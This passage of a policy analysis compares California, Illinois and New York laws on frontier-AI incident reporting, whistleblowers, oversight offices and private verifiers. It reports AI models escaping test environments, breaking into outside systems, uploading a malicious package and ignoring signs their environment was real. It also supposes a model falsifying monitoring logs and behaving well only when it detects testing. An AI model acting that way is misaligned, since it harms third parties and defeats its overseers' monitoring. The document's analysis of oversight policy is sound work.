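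Employees are the other source of information that a developer doesn't fully control. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a *covered employee* who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee on the investigation every month, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused.

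The remedies are fairly strong. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also block the dismissal while the case continues, and can order a losing developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers probably doesn't, even if that engineer is the first to notice a model copying itself to an outside computer. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general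 whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. But that law covers only reports of lawbreaking, and the server engineer may have seen something dangerous but legal.

### Applying the definition to the 2026 incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

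This analysis assumes that the models exceeded the law's computing threshold, which seems likely for systems this capable. The provision on model weights doesn't apply, because the models attacked other people's systems and nobody tampered with or stole the models' own weights. The provision on loss of control comes closer to applying. The act doesn't define the term, and a developer could argue that the models did what their testers had asked and that the network was at fault. The finding that the models ignored signs that the target was real suggests that Anthropic did lose some control over them. But the event also has to cause death or bodily injury, and these break-ins aren't known to have injured anyone.

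The provision on deception requires no injury. The exception for evaluations would not have excused Anthropic from reporting, since it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and these tests were designed to elicit hacking. But the provision applies only to deception aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring, so it would not cover a malicious package that deceives the programmers who download it. Anthropic found no concealment, so the incidents probably did not have to be reported under this provision either. SB 53 gives the state no procedure for checking Anthropic's finding.

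The provision on catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the conduct that can create such a risk, and the break-ins arguably fit. It then requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the catastrophe itself must happen, with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. On a looser reading, a small harm would be enough if the same conduct had foreseeably risked a disaster, so a malicious package that damaged a few computers might qualify if it could also have shut down hospitals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill separate from the law Illinois enacted, avoids the ambiguity by including the casualty and damage figures in this part of its definition.

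On the natural reading, the four incidents meet parts of the definition but none of its provisions in full. The same problem arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the attack was "the first very big example" of AI breaking out of its test environment. But the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office considers the question unsettled. Either position is bad for the law, because a developer unsure whether it must report has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

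A company that volunteers information chooses when to publish it and what to leave out, and a less forthcoming competitor can stay silent. A defender of SB 53 could still point out that the public learned of these incidents anyway. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the attorney general some power over companies' voluntary statements.

### Why California moved to widen the definition

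The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 18, 2026) recommends expanded incident reporting and cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations followed a September executive order, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) connects to alarm over rogue AI. SB 53's updating process could not have expanded incident reporting, because the Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions of models and developers but is not required to review its definition of an incident.

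Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the Anthropic incidents reportable, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The bill's requirement that companies disclose loss-of-control incidents, like the attack on Hugging Face, is more relevant to them. It would restore some of what legislators removed in September 2025, when they limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

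Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. He said in the same CalMatters story, which Lost Coast Outpost republished, that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 and now supports AB 1, said the law had perhaps made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

There are reasonable arguments for a narrow definition. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. A broad duty to report could also bury officials in reports of trivial faults, since models often misbehave in the tests developers run to find such faults. But a model that breaks into a stranger's computer has demonstrated a risk even if it does little damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses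 for the same reason, since a near miss reveals much the same failure as a collision.

The separate Illinois bill would make a loss of control reportable, even without an injury, if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That might have covered the Anthropic incidents, but the developer would still have had to judge whether the risk had materially increased. A rule that named specific events, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission, would leave a developer much less room to decide that it had nothing to report.

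### Triage, detail and coverage

A wider definition would bring more reports, and officials would have to decide which ones needed attention. Ziosi and colleagues identify this triage as one of three choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The others are how detailed a developer's safety framework should be and which companies the law should cover. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to ensure the government gets enough information about the serious ones.

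If AB 1 had been in force in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services might have received dozens of reports in a few months. An official with only a date and a short statement for each could not easily tell a harmless configuration error from a model that was learning to evade its developer. To sort the reports, the office would need to know at least which model was involved, what access it had, whether it was still running and whether other companies' models might do the same. However, developers would need more time to write longer reports, so the office would hear about emergencies later. A brief first notice with a mandatory follow-up would address both needs, but SB 53 makes the follow-up optional.

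SB 53 holds developers to the commitments in their own safety frameworks, which encourages vague commitments unless the state insists on detail. A developer that names specific tests and safeguards could be penalized for skipping them, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" when a model shows dangerous capabilities gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce. A developer with little revenue could also train a model as capable as OpenAI's without being required to produce a framework.

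The Carnegie study is well informed but not fully independent of the policy it examines. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group that produced the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. The study credits the approach with empowering government bodies to verify what companies say. This overstates what SB 53 does, since the law requires officials to review incident reports but gives them few ways to test those reports.

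California does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. The annual reports that begin in January 2027 should show whether developers have filed any. A total of zero could mean either that no serious incidents occurred or that the definition of a reportable incident excluded those that did.

### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as Public Act 104-0538, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the news site MeriTalk SLG. The act gives the main role to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the state's counterpart to California's Office of Emergency Services.

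Illinois uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the Anthropic break-ins would probably not have been reportable there either. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, less than a month before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the legislature could not have considered those incidents. The two laws differ mostly in the rules surrounding the report.

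| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Public list of large developers | None | Published by the agency |
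| First annual incident report | From January 2027 | By January 2029 |
| Who recommends changes to the law | Department of Technology, on three definitions | Emergency management agency, on any part of the act |

The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois's 72-hour limit matches New York's. When the clock starts may matter as much as how long it runs. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. In Illinois, the clock starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. California and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

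Illinois closes one of the gaps in California's approach by sending reports to the attorney general as well as the agency, so the official who can sue will see every report. Illinois also lets the agency that reviews incidents recommend changes to the act. In California, the Office of Emergency Services will know which incidents developers report, but the Department of Technology, which advises on definitions, has no guaranteed access to the reports.

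From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee that helps fund the law's administration before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement names the company, its offices, its major owners and three contacts for officials. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so people will no longer have to infer which companies are covered from scattered reports about computing power. But the list relies on companies to identify themselves, and a developer that keeps its computing figures secret could stay off it until somebody challenged its failure to file.

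The annual audits restore a check that California's legislators removed, and they begin two years earlier than that check would have. An auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks and public disclosures. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to determine whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor may still find a missed report, because the developer must follow its framework, which has to explain how it identifies and responds to incidents.

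Illinois also protects whistleblowers more broadly than California does. Covered employees can report concerns directly to the emergency management agency, which SB 53 doesn't list among the recipients of a protected report. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. This rule would protect the server engineer who falls outside California's definition for reporting the escaping model. But most frontier developers are based in California, so the Illinois protections probably apply to few of the people with something to report.

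## New York's oversight office inside its financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act requires much the same of developers as the California and Illinois laws, but it also creates an office, DIGIT, to administer it. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Unlike the California agency that receives safety reports, DIGIT has a general power to write regulations. It has started registering developers, but none of them has to file a safety report yet because the act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

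### How the act changed

The legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Like California's SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back. She eventually agreed to sign the legislature's text if lawmakers passed her changes the following year, according to the news report *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

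New Yorkers call the promised changes a *chapter amendment*, which lets a governor rewrite parts of a bill without vetoing it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the memo in which Hochul made her signature conditional on the amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

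Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump issued his order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amendment repealed the whole article signed in December and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from SB 53.

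| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited for certain risks | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Unredacted safety documents | Open to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general | Developer keeps them for five years |
| Oversight office | None in the text, though Hochul announced one | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
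| Registration and ownership | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | None | Every three months |
| Effective date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit and access to unredacted documents among the duties in the December text. The maximum penalties also fell to $1 million and $3 million. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported maximums of $10 million and $30 million for the original text.

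Hochul had a point about specificity. If the law bans releasing a model that creates too much risk, a developer has to guess what a court will consider too much. But the annual audit and the requirement to let officials read an unredacted safety plan were specific, and the amendment removed both. In exchange, New York gained a permanent office with the power to add some requirements later.

The most likely reason New York chose the Department of Financial Services is its record in cybersecurity. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2026 that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Under the department's cybersecurity regulation, a bank or insurer assesses its own risks, writes a security program to match and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. The RAISE Act works in nearly the same way. The department also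 already charged the companies it supervises for the cost of supervision, as the act now requires for AI developers.

### A developer's year

A privately held company that trains frontier models, earns $2 billion a year and offers a chatbot to New Yorkers, for example, must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT by January 1, 2027. Without this statement, which is much like the one in Illinois, the company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's bill gives DIGIT no power to refuse a complete statement, so the process is registration rather than licensing.

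Besides addresses and contacts, a private company's statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the company, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever benefits from or controls the shares, even if they are registered in another name. A publicly traded company lists only those who own at least 50 percent, and most large publicly traded companies have no such owner. A chip maker with a 10 percent stake would therefore appear in the statement only if the developer were private. Lawmakers may have reasoned that federal securities filings already identify the big shareholders of publicly traded companies.

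DIGIT could learn from ownership information that a foreign state's investment fund or a major supplier had bought into a developer, but the act doesn't specify how the office should respond. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act excludes contact details from the list but doesn't specify whether the list will include owners.

A statement lasts two years, but the company must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or anything in the statement changes materially. A company that files in December 2026 could wait until December 2028 to renew, unless, for example, a funding round brings in a new 5 percent owner.

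The company must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. After any material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York and California require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the company can use the one it wrote for California. The company doesn't need DIGIT's approval for the framework and doesn't have to send the office a copy. DIGIT can read the public version, but the company may have removed trade secrets and security details from it. The company must explain these redactions and keep the removed passages for five years, but no clause entitles DIGIT to see them.

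New York also copied California's requirement that companies file confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In New York, companies send these to DIGIT. The attack on Hugging Face showed why unreleased models matter. Most of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the public had never used (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

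A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use any other schedule, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider asking for less frequent summaries. The office could use such a request to bargain, for instance by accepting two summaries a year if they included test results. A short-staffed office might also agree just to have less to read.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company's engineers discover falsified monitoring logs, as in the California example, and conclude that this qualifies as an incident. The company's report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, instead of March 16. As in Illinois, the reporting period can begin before the company finishes investigating. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that a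 company that has alerted the police must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours.

New York's shorter deadline means officials learn of incidents sooner, but companies must report the same kinds of incidents as in California, because New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. It also copied the short form and the optional follow-up. A company that reports after three days will usually know less than one that reports after fifteen, so the lack of a required follow-up is a bigger problem in New York.

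DIGIT must review the report and may then send it, or any of the quarterly summaries, to other government bodies. It can weigh the incident's severity, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It must consider sending the report to the attorney general but can decide not to. That decision matters because only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or hiding an incident. New York's rule is weaker than the one in Illinois, where the attorney general receives every incident report directly. Reports remain exempt from New York's freedom of information law after DIGIT passes them on, which should make the office more willing to share them.

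### Regulations and the annual report

DIGIT may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with SB 53, which gives its oversight agency no such broad power. The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and delivering frontier AI frameworks to the office.

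DIGIT could use this power to fix several weaknesses in the statute. It could require a second report 30 days after an incident, explaining the cause and the remedy, or require developers to submit their frameworks. It could define how much extra risk counts as "materially increased." It probably could not lower the computing threshold of 10^26 operations or the revenue threshold of $500 million, because the legislature set those figures in the act.

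A rule requiring developers to report any model that enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if nobody is hurt, would be harder to defend. Developers could argue that DIGIT was rewriting the legislature's definition of an incident. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT would have a decent reply, since the act expressly allows for reporting beyond what it already requires, but the act says only that the office may "consider" such requirements. A rule on follow-up reports would be much safer, because the act mentions that kind of information.

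Broad power to make rules could also lead DIGIT to tell developers how to run their safety tests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. That is a good reason for DIGIT to begin with rules about what developers report. Reports on the causes of incidents would remain useful even after a required test became obsolete, which could happen within a year.

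From January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may include recommended changes to any part of the act. It goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two technology committees. The act does not require DIGIT to publish it.

DIGIT may add anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as it protects trade secrets and security. The anonymity rule covers only incidents, so the office could name the companies when it compares their published frameworks and explain which frameworks are too vague to enforce. This comparison might do more to improve the frameworks than a count of incidents, which could easily be zero.

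### What exists at the end of 2026

The act refers only to "an office" within the department. Hochul named it DIGIT in January 2026 and gave it a wider job than the RAISE Act requires. It would oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Tech:NYC (2026), a technology industry group, called the proposal "forward-thinking" and praised the consistency it would bring. The industry may have liked the prospect of a predictable regulator, or not expected a demanding one.

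On September 21, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The state had already promised to open registration in November, which left him less than two months to prepare.

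DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A spokesperson declined to detail what the state would do about companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act provides for a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, so the main uncertainty is how readily DIGIT would use it.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help investigators elsewhere in her office with technical questions, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) noted that the unit was still hiring. New York will therefore have two small teams of AI specialists in different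 parts of the government, with DIGIT holding the reports and James's unit bringing the lawsuits.

The unit will have some of its own sources of information. In September, James's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so workers who use the portal must rely on the state's general labor law for protection.

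News coverage of DIGIT's launch mentions no proposed or final regulations. A New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it, which takes months. Developers may well have to file their first quarterly summaries and incident reports with little guidance beyond the text of the act.

### A superintendent or a board

DIGIT answers to one person, the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent. California's vetoed board would have had nine members.

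A single superintendent can act faster than a nine-member board. If the company with the falsified logs reported that the model was still running, the superintendent could send the report to the attorney general and federal agencies within hours. A board would need a quorum, and New York's Open Meetings Law would require it to announce its meeting and give a reason for closing it to the public, though it could let its staff pass on urgent reports. Speed also matters less to an office with so few decisions to make. Hochul has said that the state could look into an AI "kill switch," but the act gives neither DIGIT nor the superintendent the power to shut down a model. Public meetings slow a board down, but they have some value because outsiders can learn why it decided as it did.

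A board is more independent than a superintendent only if its members are hard to remove. California's proposed board didn't meet that condition, so the governor's five appointees would have had little more freedom than a superintendent. The RAISE Act doesn't protect DIGIT's leaders from removal either, so the office will probably be about as strict as the governor wants.

Hochul weakened the act after the industry lobbied against it, but later, at the portal's opening, she attacked "tech moguls" and warned of a "race to the AI cliff." A developer deciding how candid to be in its quarterly summaries can't know which attitude the next governor will take.

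Continuity is harder to judge. A new governor will often choose a new superintendent, who may care little about AI. The department's career staff would remain, but DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, and it could lose most of its expertise if a couple of people resigned. A board with staggered terms would keep some experienced members through a change of governor. But a board can stop working if nobody fills its vacancies. The federal Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and could not rule on their petitions for review.

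A board's clearest advantage is its range of expertise. DIGIT can hire the kinds of specialists for whom California's board would have reserved seats, but the act doesn't require it to, and the superintendent can overrule them. Lawmakers could have kept the single head and added an expert panel whose advice the superintendent had to answer in writing. That would have provided much of the benefit of a board without slowing urgent decisions.

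### Bank supervision and AI expertise

The argument for using a financial regulator is that it already knows how to supervise large, complicated companies. Banks, like AI developers, understand their own risks far better than any official does. The department's examiners are used to reading confidential documents and noticing when a company's written policy doesn't match its behavior. The department also oversees companies that use AI. In September 2026, it told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models could require them to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

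Much of that skill depends on powers that the RAISE Act does not give DIGIT. Examiners can inspect a bank's loans on site and question its managers, and the department can close a failing bank. DIGIT will receive summaries and short statements, but it has no express right to inspect a model or interview an engineer. Even with its full powers, the department was supervising Signature Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. If examiners with access to a bank's books can miss how fragile it is, an office that sees only what AI developers choose to summarize will miss more.

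The department also lacks experience with AI models. An examiner who can judge a bank's capital may not know whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons was hard enough, or whether the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Gilman's background suits the registration system, the deadlines and the written policies, but other people will have to judge the science. Otherwise, DIGIT could confirm that a framework covers every required topic but fail to notice that the tests it describes are poor.

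Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at the state university in Binghamton on the day the portal opened. The center will test frontier systems independently and train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The center will also help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, as Chip Dispatch reported. It could supply much of the missing expertise for publicly available models. For unreleased models, it would need the developers' cooperation, because the act doesn't require them to give it access.

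The alternatives also had problems. The homeland security division in the December text mainly prepares for attacks and disasters rather than supervising companies. A new agency could have hired AI specialists from the start, but it would also have had to set up billing, hearings and secure filing, all of which the Department of Financial Services already had. The act takes effect only nine months after the amendment, so an existing department was probably the quicker choice. The department's greatest weakness may be that AI oversight must compete for the superintendent's attention, since a bank at risk of failing will seem more urgent than a quarterly summary of AI risks.

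## Independent verification organizations and auditors

A state that is short of AI experts can certify private organizations that employ them and let those organizations examine developers. California adopted this approach in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813 lets the state designate *independent verification organizations*, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organization or auditor, so for now the system depends on companies that volunteer.

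### Regulatory markets

The idea owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on law and AI. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and revokes the licenses of those that do poor work.

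Private regulation is attractive for frontier AI because a private regulator can hire skilled staff by paying salaries close to those of the AI companies. It can also change its tests the week a new model appears, whereas a state agency may need months to adopt a rule.

Companies may choose whichever verifier is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results, which works best where results are easy to measure, such as the smoke from a factory. Officials can't judge a verifier of catastrophic risk by how many catastrophes occur, so they would have to use indirect signs, such as how often it missed a dangerous ability that somebody else later found in the same model.

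California adopted only part of this plan. The state can withdraw a verifier's designation, but it does not set the level of safety that verifiers must ensure, and companies do not have to hire them.

### What the two laws provide

Academic institutions, nonprofits, companies and individuals can all apply to become verifiers. The Government Operations Agency must write the application rules. An applicant submits its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes, and documents that let the agency check its statements, according to the text of SB 813 in CalMatters' bill record. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses in its operations and management. Because the agency only has to "consider" these points, it can decide how strict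 to be.

An auditor under AB 1405 has the narrower job of checking the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For example, a verifier might test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, while an auditor might check whether the developer ran the pathogen tests it promised in the safety framework it published under SB 53.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the auditors' independence rules are much more specific than the verifiers':

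- An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. An ordinary fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a monitoring system that it built for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- A client's former employee must wait 12 months before auditing anything that they had a material part in there.

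An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can open job talks with the developer within days of signing a report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

| | Verifier under SB 813 | Auditor under AB 1405 |
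|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| How it qualifies | The agency reviews its expertise, methods and independence | It files information about itself and pays an annual fee |
| Payment | The assessed company may pay market rates, but never according to the result | Reasonable compensation |
| Who must receive the findings | Nobody | The audited company |
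| Grounds for losing its status | Poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest, bad records, doubtful integrity or weak cybersecurity | Any violation of the act |

From January 2029, only auditors on the registry may sell audits covered by AB 1405, so removal would end that part of an auditor's business. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. An organization that loses its SB 813 designation gives up only the title and can still test models for anyone who will pay. Neither law gives the agency any power over a developer that receives a bad report.

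The registry may cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to an agency estimate in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill. If 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year to cover that, which would drive out small nonprofits. Taxpayers will probably have to pay for much of it at first.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield and its commission

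By late March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten SB 813 to have the attorney general designate private bodies that would certify AI models. Certification would have been an *affirmative defense* in injury lawsuits. A developer could have defeated a suit by proving that the model was certified at the time of the injury, unless the victim alleged intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a company with immunity has less reason to be careful, and that victims would have to bear losses they did not cause. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry. A few private organizations, including Fathom, could therefore have decided when an injured person had any chance of compensation.

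McNerney weakened the liability shield within days of the committee's hearing. The May 2025 version, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations analyzed, would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but allowed victims to try to prove otherwise. By January 2026, the presumption had also been removed.

Removing the shield was right for victims, but it also removed developers' main reason to volunteer. A Senate floor analysis records that Fathom had defended the bill partly as a way to align business incentives, and that the trade group TechNet complained that the January version lacked clear incentives.

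That version put a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission in charge of choosing the verifiers. An early draft protected the commission's independence better than SB 1047 would have protected that of the Board of Frontier Models. Members could have been removed only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, could have held shares in AI developers only through mutual funds or similar funds, and could not have worked for a verifier for a year after leaving. By June, legislators had replaced most of these rules with a simpler plan for a seven-member commission that would write standards for auditors. Two members would have represented companies that develop or use AI.

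The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard two main complaints about this commission in July. The advocacy group Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many of its members, and McNerney agreed to let each house of the legislature choose one. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not judge AI standards for every field, including hospitals, banks and power grids. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's usual public rulemaking process.

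On August 24, legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to develop standards, according to *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that welcomed both changes. The bill record gives no official reason. The committee had suggested working groups to supply the expertise that the commission lacked, and the final law keeps those groups. The Chamber's objection was fair for a body with such a broad remit, but weaker for frontier models, where a few dangers matter most. Legislators could therefore have narrowed the commission's job instead of removing it.

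The final law gives an audit only a modest legal effect. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a standard "identified" under the act is relevant but not conclusive. For instance, if a hospital sues a developer after a cyberattack, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the hospital can reply that the audit missed the weakness that mattered. The hospital might also cite the audit if it contained warnings that the developer ignored.

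The Business Software Alliance complains that the act doesn't explain how a standard is identified. It also fears that companies will buy audits defensively, in case a jury holds the lack of one against them. The first complaint is sound, and the agency should settle the question before a court has to. The second is less worrying for frontier developers because, with the liability shield gone, fear of looking careless in court may be the law's best means of persuading them to volunteer for audits. The act also says that it creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

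### Executive Order N-9-26

California Governor Newsom tried to speed up the implementation of both laws nine days after they were enacted. His *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the rules for verifiers, eight months before the statutory deadline. The agency must open the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029.

The agency must post its criteria by May 1, but neither the order nor SB 813 sets a date for designating the first verifier. The registry will open early, but registration will be optional for 13 months because the ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029, a statutory date the governor can't change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either deadline, and the next governor could cancel the order and return to the statutory dates.

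The order also asked the agency whether four changes to state law would be technically feasible and effective:

- Large frontier developers would have to place verifiers inside their laboratories to carry out regular audits and evaluations.
- A verifier would have to check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Developers would have to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a verifier would test it on an ongoing basis.
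- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Only the legislature can impose such duties on companies, so the order asked for recommendations. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The first two changes would impose the legal requirements that a regulatory market needs and SB 813 lacks. The Governor of California announced that the state's November report recommended mandatory independent testing.

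The second change has a flaw, however, because private verifiers would both decide whether the standards are adequate and check developers' documents against them. In Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government keeps the job of judging the standards.

### From application to finding

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory of 25 scientists, which tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, applies for designation in June 2027. The agency has to decide whether the laboratory's methods are sound. The Business Software Alliance objects that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, track record or independent validation of an applicant's methods, so the state could designate organizations of very uneven quality.

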